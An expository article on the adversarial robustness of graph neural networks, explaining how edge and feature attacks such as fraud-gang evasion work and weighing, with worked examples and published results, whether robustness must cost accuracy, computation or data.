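# The cost of robustness in graph neural networks: what safety takes in accuracy, computation and data

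## How graph neural networks classify, how they are attacked and how safety is measured

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about items in a network, such as accounts on a social platform or papers that cite one another. An ordinary classifier uses only an item's own description, while a GNN also uses the items linked to it. This often makes the GNN more accurate, but it also means that someone who cannot edit an item may still change its prediction by adding or removing a link. Robustness means that predictions stay correct under the worst tampering of a stated size. Researchers have studied it for GNNs since 2018 and have proposed many defences, which can reduce accuracy on untouched data, increase computing time or require extra data. They disagree about how large these drawbacks have to be.

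### An example: finding fake accounts

*Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) describes how a platform can treat fake account detection as a graph problem. Each account is a node, and each friendship or follow is an edge. Every node has features, which are numbers that describe the account, such as its age or how often it posts. Every node also has a label, "fake" or "real", but the platform knows only a few of the labels and wants to predict the rest.

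Links help to detect fake accounts because they are harder to forge than profiles. A fraudster can write any profile, and generative AI helps to make it convincing, but a friendship forms only if the other account accepts. Some real accounts do accept, though, and some fake accounts try to connect to as many real ones as possible. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, explains that this helps them because the real neighbours dilute the signal of fraud when a model averages over an account's neighbours. Gangs can also create new accounts for this purpose. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated gangs that add nodes, with features and links, so that a detector classifies their fraudulent nodes as benign. The simulations covered spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud.

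### One layer, worked by hand

The graph convolutional network (GCN) is a widely used GNN and the usual target in robustness research. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, build it from layers of this form:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

$H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row of numbers per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is the table of features, $X$. The adjacency matrix $A$ holds a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix, $\tilde A = A + I$, links every node to itself, so that its own values count too. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of links, self-link included. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.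 For a single node $i$ with neighbours $N(i)$ the formula reads

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{h_j^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}}\right), \qquad \tilde d_i = 1 + \text{number of neighbours of } i.$$

So the layer collects the values of a node and its neighbours, scales each one down according to how many links the two nodes have, and adds them up. This is message passing. Kipf and Welling's classifier stacks two such layers,

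$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2},$$

where softmax turns each row into class probabilities. With two layers, a prediction depends on everything within two steps of the node.

Now take four accounts in a chain, A–B–C–D. A and B are fake, C and D are real. Each has one feature, a suspicion score computed from its profile: −1 for A, 3 for B, −1 for C and −3 for D. To keep the arithmetic short, set the weight to 1, leave out $\sigma$, and read a positive result as "fake". The accounts at the ends have $\tilde d = 2$ and those in the middle have $\tilde d = 3$. The result for A is therefore

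$$\frac{-1}{\sqrt{2\cdot 2}} + \frac{3}{\sqrt{2\cdot 3}} = -0.50 + 1.22 = 0.72,$$

and the layer classifies A correctly as fake. Suppose A now persuades D to accept a friend request. The chain closes into a ring, every account has $\tilde d = 3$, and the result for A becomes $(-1 + 3 - 3)/3 = -0.33$. One edge has turned the prediction to "real".

| Account | True label | Feature | Result on the chain | Result after adding A–D |
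|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fake | −1 | 0.72 | −0.33 |
| B | fake | 3 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| C | real | −1 | −0.56 | −0.33 |
| D | real | −3 | −1.91 | −1.67 |

A and C have identical profiles, so the layer tells them apart only by their neighbours on the chain. A rule that ignores edges and uses only the sign of the feature gets A wrong and the other three right. Its accuracy is 75%, compared with the layer's 100%, but no friend request can change its answers.

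### What an attacker may change, and how much

Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, a textbook, sorts attacks by when they happen. In an evasion attack the model is already trained, and the attacker alters the data it takes as input. The edge A–D was an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack the attacker alters the data before training, so the weights themselves go wrong. Poisoning is the harder problem to solve exactly, since the attacker has to work out how training will respond to every candidate change:

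$$\max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} O\left(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\right) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L\left(f_\theta(\hat G)\right).$$

$O$ measures the attacker's success, $L$ is the training loss, $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\Phi(G)$ is the set of altered graphs that the rules allow. In an evasion attack the weights stay fixed, so there is no inner problem to solve.

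The attacker may add or remove edges, rewrite features or, when poisoning, flip training labels. A budget caps the number of changes. A global budget covers the whole graph, and a local budget covers each node separately. For edge changes with features left alone, Günnemann writes the two together as

$$\Phi(G) = \left\{\hat G : \|A - \hat A\|_0 \le \Delta^{\text{glob}} \ \text{ and } \ \|A_i - \hat A_i\|_0 \le \Delta_i^{\text{loc}} \text{ for every node } i\right\},$$

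where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ and $A_i$ is the row of node $i$. The local cap matters more than it may seem. Cora, a citation network that serves as a standard test graph, has 2,708 papers and a little over 5,000 links. A global budget of 5% allows more than 250 edge changes, and without a local cap the attacker can pile them onto a handful of papers.

The setting also affects which attacks make sense. In the transductive setting, the nodes to be classified are already in the graph during training, but without their labels. In the inductive setting, they are added later, as new accounts are. Günnemann considers poisoning the more natural threat in the transductive setting, where no future test data exist, although researchers study every combination of attack and setting.

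An attacker can do real damage with only a few changes to a graph. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports about 453,000 experiments run under one protocol. On Cora, Nettack, one of the earliest attacks on GNNs, needed only a single change per target to make a GCN misclassify 29.6% of the targeted nodes, all of which it had classified correctly before the attack. This figure covers only the 50 nodes targeted in each run, so it doesn't measure the fall in accuracy over the whole graph. The targets include the ten nodes with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten that the model classified most confidently and the ten it classified least confidently, and the attacker gets a separate budget of changes for each target.

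Poisoning can lower a GNN's overall accuracy. Günnemann reports that in an experiment he ran with Daniel Zügner, changing 5% of the edges lowered test accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. On one dataset the poisoned GNN did worse than a logistic regression that ignored the graph. Most of the harm came from the learned weights. Weights learned from the poisoned graph performed badly even on the original graph, while weights learned from the original graph lost hardly any accuracy on the poisoned one.

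Robustness matters even without an attacker. Gene interaction networks, for example, often contain spurious edges, and a worst-case analysis covers accidental errors as well as deliberate changes.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct on unaltered data. Robust accuracy is the share that stay correct under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share that are correct and proven not to change under any alteration within a stated budget. The measure of interest, accuracy under the worst allowed alteration, lies between certified and robust accuracy.

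With only four accounts, every possible attack can be checked. The attacker may change one edge anywhere in the graph, chosen separately for each account, so there are six possible changes, three deletions and three additions. A tester who tries only additions flips the classification of A (by adding A–D) and B (by adding B–D) and reports a robust accuracy of 50%. But deleting C–D flips C as well. Only D is classified correctly under all six changes, so the true worst-case accuracy is 25%, and the tester's weaker attack made the model look safer than it is.

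A certificate errs in the other direction, by failing to certify nodes that are safe. Real graphs have too many possible changes to check them all. Cora has about 3.7 million single edge changes and nearly seven trillion pairs of them, so a proof usually has to rest on a simpler bound. For D, one such bound adds the limits of two terms. D's own term is never above −1, and a link to B adds at most $3/\sqrt{2\cdot 2} = 1.5$. The sum of these limits is 0.5, which is positive, so the bound fails to certify D and certified accuracy is 0%. D is in fact safe, but the bound misses this because it ignores that the two terms cannot reach their limits together.

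The gap can be very large on real models. Ngo and colleagues also attacked a GCN on Squirrel, a graph whose linked nodes often belong to different classes. With a budget of one, Nettack flipped 1.9% of the targets, while PR-BCD, an attack designed for large graphs, flipped 69.9%. A tester using only Nettack would have judged the model almost perfectly robust. Researchers therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being tested. Günnemann sorts predictions into robust, non-robust and unknown, where "unknown" means that both the proof and the attack failed. He adds that the size of the unknown group reflects the quality of the attacks and certificates and does not clearly indicate how robust the model is.

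Worst-case accuracy also depends on whether the attacker may choose a different change for each node. In the example, no single edge change flips the prediction for more than one account. If the attacker must use one altered graph for all four predictions, worst-case accuracy is therefore 75% rather than the earlier 25%, with the same model and budget. Published figures are comparable only if they were measured under the same rule.

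These measures mean little without clean accuracy, because a model that labels every account "real" is perfectly robust but useless. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter test to certificates against edge changes. They treat a certificate as trivial wherever its certified accuracy is below the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, since such a network withstands any number of edge changes. The feature-only rule above puts this threshold at 75%.

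### Why graphs are not images

Much of the theory of robustness comes from image classifiers, and four differences limit how far it carries over.

Most nodes have few neighbours. In the version of Cora that Kipf and Welling used, a paper has four links on average, so one or two changes can replace much of the evidence used to classify it. Ngo and colleagues found that well-connected nodes were much harder to attack. Even without a defence, the attacks changed the predicted class of only 5% to 28% of them.

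Nodes in a graph also affect one another's predictions, whereas changing one image does not affect a trained classifier's predictions for other images. Adding or removing one edge changes the values that several nodes receive. In the example, adding A–D changed all four results. An attacker can even affect a node's result without changing the node or its own links.

An edge is either present or absent, so an attacker or a defender faces a hard combinatorial search over possible edge changes. They cannot follow the gradient in small steps, as they could when adjusting the brightness of a pixel.

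The last difference causes the most argument. A person can confirm that an altered photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, but nobody can check a graph with thousands of nodes by looking at it. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) points out that even small budgets let an attacker disconnect many nodes from all their original neighbours. If an account labelled "real" drops all its old friends and joins a fraud ring, that label may no longer be correct, and a model that keeps predicting it is over-robust rather than safe.

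### The Bayes classifier and a graph with known odds

To decide whether a change has altered the right answer, one needs a standard for the right answer. The Bayes classifier supplies it. Given everything observed and the true process that generated the data, it picks the most probable label:

$$f^*(X, A, y)_v = \arg\max_{c}\; P\left[y_v = c \mid X, A, y\right],$$

where $v$ is the node in question and $y$ on the right stands for the known labels of the other nodes. No rule has higher expected accuracy. For any given observation, choosing label $c$ is wrong with probability $1 - P[y_v = c \mid \dots]$, and the most probable label makes that as small as it can be.

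Nobody knows the process that generates real networks, so theorists work with artificial graphs, mainly the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM). In the two-class version that Gosch, Sturm and colleagues use, a fair coin toss decides each node's class. The node's features come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, centred on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. The two centres are $K\sigma$ apart, so a larger $K$ makes the classes easier to distinguish by their features. Two nodes link with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't.

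The graphs have 1,000 nodes, and $p = 0.63\%$ and $q = 0.15\%$ were chosen to imitate Cora. These values give a node about three links to its own class and fewer than one to the other. At $K = 0.1$ the features are almost useless, and the best possible rule without edges is right 50.8% of the time, compared with 89.7% for the best rule with edges. At $K = 1.5$ the figures are 76.5% and 93.1%. At $K = 5$ they are 99.3% and 99.8%, so the edges hardly matter.

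The model also shows how many links it takes to change the right answer. For a new node with features $x_v$, $n_1$ neighbours in class 1 and $n_0$ in class 0, the log-odds in favour of class 1 are approximately

$$\frac{2\,\mu\cdot x_v}{\sigma^2} + (n_1 - n_0)\,\ln\frac{p}{q},$$

because the evidence from all the nodes it does not link to nearly cancels when the classes are of equal size. With these values of $p$ and $q$, each neighbour is worth $\ln 4.2 \approx 1.44$. The features of a typical class 1 node are worth $K^2/2$, or about 1.13 at $K = 1.5$, which is less than a single neighbour. Such a node with three neighbours in its own class and one in the other has log-odds of about 4.0. Three new links to the other class subtract 4.3, and the most probable label flips. Three edge changes is an ordinary budget in this literature.

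### Three costs and three views

Defences can reduce accuracy, require more computation and use data in the form of labels and edges. A model that gives less weight to edges is harder to fool by changing them, but less accurate where edges are informative. Training against attacks requires constructing new ones at every training step, and one common kind of certificate needs predictions on thousands of altered copies of the graph. Graphs tend to have few labels even before a defence is added. Kipf and Welling trained on Cora with 20 labels per class, 140 in all, while CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, has 50,000 training images.

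There are three views on whether robustness reduces accuracy. The first is that it must, because the evidence an attacker can alter is often evidence that a good prediction needs. The second is that the two do not conflict if robustness covers only changes that leave the most probable label the same. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a node newly added to a graph. The third is that robustness does reduce accuracy, but only up to a limit that one can calculate or at least estimate.

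## The case that robustness must cost accuracy

Some evidence is useful but easy to falsify. A classifier that relies on it loses accuracy when someone falsifies it, but ignoring it makes a classifier less accurate even on unaltered data. In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about data with no links between items, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The argument carries over to graphs, where edges are often this kind of evidence.

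### One reliable feature and a hundred weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues consider items with two equally common labels, +1 and −1. Each item has one reliable feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and many weak features, each slightly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 100 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.3 for items labelled +1 and −0.3 for items labelled −1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 62% of the time. Averaging all 100 cuts the standard deviation to 0.1, which puts the mean three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

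Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.6, which is less than the natural spread of a weak feature. A shift of 0.6 moves the mean of the weak features from 0.3 to −0.3, and the averaging rule's accuracy drops from 99.87% to 0.13%. The same shift can only move the reliable feature from 1 to 0.4, which leaves its sign unchanged, so a rule that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

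One might hope that some cleverer combination of the features would score well in both cases. The theorem rules this out. Take an attacked item whose label is +1 and whose reliable feature is also +1, while its weak features now centre on −0.3. Statistically, it is identical to an untouched item labelled −1 whose reliable feature happens to be wrong. A classifier cannot treat the two differently, so whatever makes it right about one makes it wrong about the other. But 95% of attacked items have a correct reliable feature, while only 5% of untouched items have a wrong one. One percentage point of clean error therefore allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy:

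$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{0.95}{0.05}\times \text{clean error}.$$

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under this attack |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 95% | 95% |

Accuracy under attack also cannot exceed clean accuracy, so no classifier can exceed 95% under attack, and reaching that figure means giving up almost five points of clean accuracy. More training data would not help, because the inequality holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of how the data are generated.

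### The same argument on a graph

In the CSBM, the artificial graph from the previous section, edges correspond to the weak features. Together they are highly informative, and an attacker can change them. Gosch and colleagues measured how accurately the best possible classifier labels a newly added node. At $K = 1$, where the two classes' feature means are one standard deviation apart, it labels 91.7% of new nodes correctly with access to edges and 68.4% without.

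Suppose the attacker may replace all of a node's edges. They can then delete every edge, which takes about four changes for an average node. This isolates the node whatever its class, so its lack of neighbours gives no information about its class. Neither does the rest of the graph, which existed before the node did. Only the node's features remain, and no rule that uses only features is right more than 68.4% of the time, so no classifier can have a worst-case accuracy above 68.4%. The best classifier that ignores edges reaches that figure, because changing edges cannot affect it.

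The best achievable accuracy therefore falls from 91.7% to 68.4%, a loss of 23.3 points. Gosch and colleagues do not state this loss, but it follows from their figures, and the same subtraction gives the loss for other values of $K$.

| $K$ | Best accuracy with edges | Best accuracy without edges | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 38.9 |
| 0.5 | 90.3% | 59.0% | 31.3 |
| 1 | 91.7% | 68.4% | 23.3 |
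| 2 | 94.7% | 83.4% | 11.3 |
| 3 | 97.4% | 92.6% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 99.0% | 97.5% | 1.5 |

At $K = 0.1$, a classifier that no edge change can fool is barely more accurate than a coin toss. At $K = 3$, where the features alone are nearly enough to classify nodes, the same protection lowers accuracy by 4.8 points. The loss therefore depends on how much information the edges add to the features. It can be far larger than in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, where the classifier could rely on a feature that was right 95% of the time.

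A classifier can also accept only part of the loss. At $K = 1$, consider a rule that uses a node's features when they favour one class at least as strongly as that class's average features do, and uses the edges otherwise. About 50% of nodes meet this threshold and have features that favour the correct class, while 16% meet it but have features that favour the wrong one. The rule uses edges for the remaining 34% and classifies about 90% of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is about 81%. An attacker who can replace all the edges can flip every answer that depends on them, which reduces accuracy to about 50% in the worst case. Compared with ignoring edges altogether, the rule gains about 12 points of clean accuracy and loses about 18 points of worst-case accuracy.

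The 23.3-point loss depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can change every edge of the node, and a smaller budget can only reduce the loss. The second is that the original label stays correct after the change, which defenders of the opposing view dispute. Under the second assumption the conclusion is not controversial, and Gosch and colleagues themselves write that full robustness in the conventional sense makes a classifier generalise less well.

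### Stable filters cannot separate high frequencies

The CSBM argument requires an attacker who can make large changes to a node's surroundings. Research on graph signal processing, which extends ideas such as frequency and filtering to networks, has found a related conflict for very small changes. Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, start with a graph convolution that has no nonlinear function, which they call a linear graph filter:

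$$H(S)\,x = h_0\,x + h_1\,Sx + h_2\,S^2x + \dots$$

Here $x$ holds one number per node, and $S$ is a symmetric matrix that describes the graph, such as the adjacency matrix. Multiplying by $S$ once combines the values of direct neighbours, and multiplying twice brings in values from nodes two steps away. The coefficients $h_0, h_1, \dots$ set the weight of each distance.

An eigenvector of $S$ is a pattern of node values that $S$ only rescales, by a factor $\lambda$ called its eigenvalue. Any $x$ is a sum of such patterns. The filter multiplies each pattern by $h(\lambda) = h_0 + h_1\lambda + h_2\lambda^2 + \dots$, so $\lambda$ works like a frequency and $h$ like the settings of an audio equaliser. The meaning of a high frequency depends on $S$. A common choice is the Laplacian, which has each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every link. Its eigenvalues are higher for patterns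 in which neighbours' values differ more. For the chain of four accounts in the previous section, they run from 0, for a pattern that is equal everywhere, to 3.41, for a pattern that changes sign at every link.

Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna (2019), in *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations*, give a simple example of how a small change affects a filter. Suppose every edge weight grows by a fraction $\varepsilon$. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ then becomes $(1+\varepsilon)\lambda$, so high frequencies move furthest. Growth of 10% turns an eigenvalue of 0.1 into 0.11 and an eigenvalue of 10 into 11. The filter's response at each frequency changes by

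$$h\big((1+\varepsilon)\lambda\big) - h(\lambda) \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\lambda\,h'(\lambda).$$

To keep this change below $C\varepsilon$ at every frequency, the filter has to satisfy the integral Lipschitz condition, $|\lambda h'(\lambda)| \le C$. This condition lets the response vary quickly near $\lambda = 0$ but forces it to flatten as $\lambda$ grows.

Gama and colleagues prove that the condition also gives stability under more general changes. They write the altered graph, after relabelling the nodes if necessary, as $\hat S = S + ES + SE$, where the matrix $E$ has norm at most $\varepsilon$. (A matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.) They also assume that $|h(\lambda)| \le 1$, so that the filter never amplifies its input. Then

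$$\|H(S) - H(\hat S)\| \;\le\; 2C\left(1 + \delta\sqrt N\right)\varepsilon + O(\varepsilon^2),$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes and $\delta$ measures how far the eigenvectors of $E$ differ from those of $S$. When all edges grow equally, $\delta$ is zero and the bound reduces to $2C\varepsilon + O(\varepsilon^2)$.

For other changes the bound can be too loose to be useful. Gama and colleagues note that $\delta$ can be as large as 8, which makes the factor in brackets about 417 on a graph the size of Cora. Two filters that never amplify their input can differ by at most 2. With these values and $C = 1$, the bound is already above 2 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.24%.

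The limit on what a stable filter can distinguish is much sharper. The exact form of the integral Lipschitz condition is

$$|h(\lambda_2) - h(\lambda_1)| \;\le\; C\,\frac{|\lambda_2 - \lambda_1|}{|\lambda_1 + \lambda_2|/2}.$$

With $C = 0.5$, the filter's responses at frequencies 0.1 and 1.1 can differ by up to 0.83, but its responses at 10 and 11 can differ by at most 0.05. A filter that removes the pattern at 10 and keeps the one at 11 requires a $C$ of at least 10.5. Such a filter is fragile because if all edge weights grow by 10%, the pattern it should remove moves to 11 and passes through in full.

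*Discriminability of Single-Layer Graph Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Ribeiro and Gama, 2020) expresses the same limit as a cutoff frequency, above which the response is nearly flat. Lowering $C$ makes a filter more stable but also lowers the cutoff. The slope can be at most $C/\lambda$, so halving $C$ halves the frequency above which the condition guarantees a given degree of flatness.

The conflict is therefore proven for linear filters, but it reduces accuracy only when the right labels depend on differences between high frequencies. The changes Gama and colleagues had in mind were errors in estimating the graph and drift over time, rather than attacks.

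### What nonlinear functions recover

Gama and colleagues argue that GNNs do not share this limit, because the nonlinear function between layers moves part of a high-frequency signal to low frequencies, where a stable filter can distinguish it.

For example, two linked nodes could have the values (1, −1) in one case and (2, −2) in another. Both signals are purely high-frequency, because their low-frequency part, the average, is zero. ReLU turns them into (1, 0) and (2, 0). The averages are now 0.5 and 1, so a filter in the next layer that responds only to low frequencies can distinguish the two cases.

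However, ReLU does not recover everything. The signals (1, −1) and (−1, 1) become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have the same average, so their difference remains at the high frequency. Pfrommer and colleagues showed that, in a one-layer network, two signals stay indistinguishable when the change in the nonlinear function's output between them, divided by the change in its input, is the same at every node. This ratio is 0.5 at both nodes for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but for (1, −1) and (2, −2) it is 1 at one node and 0 at the other. Their theorem assumes a strictly increasing function, which ReLU is not, but these two examples follow the same rule.

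They also prove that at least one filter has to let high frequencies through. If every filter blocks them, the nonlinear function has no high-frequency content to move, and the network distinguishes exactly the same signals as the filters alone.

The reply also depends on how the graph changes. The bound above assumes that weakly connected parts of the graph change less than strongly connected ones. Gama and colleagues also study absolute changes, which can be equally large everywhere. Stability then requires $|h(\lambda_2) - h(\lambda_1)| \le C|\lambda_2 - \lambda_1|$, which restricts the filter at low frequencies too. Moving a signal to low frequencies therefore no longer avoids the restriction, and Gama and colleagues accept that a trade-off between stability and discrimination remains. Attacks on edges are arguably closer to this case, because an inserted link has the same weight whether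 the node already had two links or two hundred.

Ordinary training does not by itself produce stable filters, so Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna add a penalty to the training loss equal to $\mu$ times the largest value of $|\lambda h'(\lambda)|$. They describe $\mu$ as adjusting the balance between performance and stability. If $\mu$ is too large, training tends to set every coefficient to zero, which makes the network perfectly stable but useless.

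In 2023 Zhan Gao, Amanda Prorok and Elvin Isufi described a trade-off that persists even with nonlinear functions, in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Representational Capacity in Graph Neural Networks*. They proved that a broad family of GNNs, including convolutional and attention-based ones, is stable to small changes in the graph. The guarantee is stronger for networks with fewer free parameters, which can represent fewer functions. For example, a network that uses the same coefficient at every node has a better guarantee than one that learns a separate coefficient for each node or edge. But a flexible network may be more stable than its guarantee implies, and a particular task may not need the flexibility.

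### Bounds from the size of the weights

Other results use the size of a network's weights to set an upper bound on how far its output can move when its input changes. They are much weaker evidence that robustness must reduce accuracy than the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which applies to every possible classifier and shows that accurate ones must be vulnerable. A low upper bound proves that a particular network is stable, but a high one does not prove that it is vulnerable.

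For example, a network might have one input $x$ and two hidden units that both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with an output equal to five times the first unit minus five times the second. The output is always zero, so no attack on the input can change it. Yet the product of the norms of its two weight matrices, $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{50} = 10$, gives an upper bound of 10 on how much the output can change per unit change in the input.

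Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, use products of norms to bound the sensitivity of a GCN. They define expected vulnerability as the probability that a random change of size at most $\varepsilon$ moves the output by more than a threshold $\tau$. For changes to features, they show that

$$\text{vulnerability} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\,\hat w}{\tau}\,\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W^{(i)}\|,$$

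where $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat w$ measures how strongly the graph spreads a change. It tends to be larger in dense graphs, where a change can travel along more paths. The proof begins by bounding the movement of the output for every allowed change, including the worst one. It then applies Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds $\tau$ with probability at most its mean divided by $\tau$.

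They derive a similar bound for changes to edges, proportional to $P(1 + LP)$, where $P$ is the product of the weight norms and $L$ is the number of layers. For a two-layer network, this expression equals 36 if both weight matrices have norm 2 and 3 if both have norm 1, so the bound is twelve times lower with the smaller norms.

This suggested a defence, the Graph Convolutional Orthonormal Robust Network (GCORN). An orthonormal weight matrix never lengthens a vector, so its norm is 1. During training, GCORN repeatedly moves each weight matrix $W$ towards the nearest orthonormal one. The simplest version of the step is

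$$W \;\leftarrow\; W\left(I + \tfrac12\left(I - W^\top W\right)\right).$$

The step acts separately on each singular value of $W$, the factor by which $W$ stretches vectors along one of its main directions. A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.94 after one step and 0.995 after two. More precise versions, which Abbahaddou and colleagues call higher-order, add terms to the formula and take longer to compute. The researchers compared three versions with an ordinary GCN on Cora, with and without random noise in the features.

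| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.2% | 68.4% | 2.8 s |
| GCORN, first order | 78.8% | 77.1% | 4.8 s |
| GCORN, second order | 79.8% | 78.3% | 8.7 s |
| GCORN, third order | 80.8% | 78.6% | 10.9 s |

GCORN also did better under a gradient-based attack on the features, a harder test than random noise, scoring 71.1% on Cora against 54.1% for the GCN. Its clean accuracy was never more than 0.4 points below the GCN's, well within the variation between runs. The visible drawback was training time, which rose by a factor of 1.7 to 3.9.

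This counts against the idea that every gain in robustness reduces accuracy. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns cases where the most accurate classifier must rely on evidence an attacker can change. The ordinary GCN may have been more sensitive than it needed to be to reach its accuracy.

### Why smaller weights are not enough

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, replace the upper bound with an exact value, for a simplified network. They leave out the ReLU functions, so the weight matrices multiply into a single matrix $W = W^{(0)}W^{(1)}\cdots W^{(L-1)}$. A change $\Delta X$ in the features then changes the output by $\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W$, where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix of the GCN. If the squares of all the changes to features add up to at most $\gamma$, the largest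 possible change in the output is

$$\max_{\|\Delta X\|_F^2 \le \gamma} \|\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W\|_2 \;=\; s\sqrt{\gamma},$$

where $s$ is the largest singular value of $W$. They state the result in squared form, as $\lambda_1\gamma$ with $\lambda_1 = s^2$.

The output change cannot be larger because the normalisation gives $\hat A$ a norm of exactly 1, the feature change has a norm of at most $\sqrt\gamma$, and $W$ can stretch it by at most $s$. Mafi and colleagues prove that all three limits can be reached at once. They call the result a separation principle because the worst feature change is a product of two parts, one that depends only on how many links each node has and one that depends only on the weights. The size of the worst output change does not depend on the graph, so adding or removing edges would not reduce it unless the weights also changed.

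They also say $\lambda_1\gamma$ is an upper bound for networks with ReLU, but this is not always true. Suppose the first layer turns $x$ into $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the second layer adds them. The output is $|x|$, which changes with $x$. Without ReLU the two parts would cancel, so $W = 0$ and the formula wrongly implies that the output cannot change. The product of the layers' separate norms, which is 2 here, is still a valid bound.

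Shrinking a network's weights lowers $s$ in the formula but does not protect the network, and Mafi and colleagues show why. A network picks the class with the highest score, so an attacker has to overcome the margin, the gap between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival. Dividing all the weights of the simplified network by the same number reduces the scores, the margins and the attacker's effect in the same proportion.

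Suppose a node has a margin of $m = 3$, while $s = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. The output can change by at most 2. The gap between two scores can change by at most $\sqrt2$ times as much, because one score can fall while the other rises. That makes 2.83, which is less than 3, so the prediction is safe. If $W$ is ten times smaller, the margin is 0.3 and the attacker can change the gap by at most 0.283. In general, a prediction of the simplified network is safe if

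$$\frac{m}{s} \;>\; \sqrt{2\gamma}.$$

Robustness therefore depends on the ratio of the margin to the largest singular value of $W$. Whether increasing this ratio reduces accuracy depends on the data. If the direction in which $W$ stretches features most is also the one that best distinguishes the classes, making the network less sensitive to it shrinks the margins too, but if that direction matters little for the task, the network can become less sensitive with almost no loss of accuracy.

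Mafi and colleagues designed a training method, SepAT, around this point. At each training step, it uses the formula to compute the worst feature change for the simplified network. It then penalises the real network, which includes ReLU, for any difference in output when that change is added to or subtracted from the features. Ordinary adversarial training has to search for a damaging change instead, which often takes dozens of passes through the network per step. They tested SepAT on Cora and two other citation networks, with a budget of $\gamma = 100$ for the whole graph.

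| Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, SepAT | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% | 82.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| CiteSeer | 69.9% | 68.2% | 15.4% | 33.2% |
| PubMed | 78.1% | 75.9% | 40.6% | 42.6% |

On Cora, SepAT lowered clean accuracy by half a point and raised accuracy under attack by 25.3 points. On PubMed, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 2.0. Mafi and colleagues attribute the small gain to SepAT protecting against changes in a single direction, which account for only about a quarter of the attack's damage on graphs like PubMed.

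Mafi and colleagues measured accuracy under the same attack that SepAT trains against and did not test attacks in other directions, so true worst-case accuracy may be much lower. Clean accuracy fell on all three graphs, as expected if robustness must reduce accuracy. But the experiment compares only two ways of training, and a different method might reach the same robustness with a smaller drop in clean accuracy.

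## The case that robustness and accuracy do not conflict

The 23.3-point loss at $K = 1$ is calculated on the assumption that a node's original label is still correct after an attacker has replaced all its edges. But if edges are evidence about a node's class, replacing them can make another class more probable, and a classifier that switches to that class is using the evidence correctly. On this view, a changed prediction is a failure only if the right answer has stayed the same, so the most accurate possible classifier is also perfectly robust.

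### A second classifier as the standard

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, developed this argument for independent data, such as photographs, which have no links between them. Theorems like that of Tsipras and colleagues imply that accurate classifiers must be vulnerable, yet people recognise images accurately and small alterations rarely fool them. Suggala and colleagues attributed this apparent contradiction to the definition of an attack. They introduced a reference classifier, whose labels are treated as correct, and counted an altered item as adversarial only if the reference classifier gives it the same label as the original.

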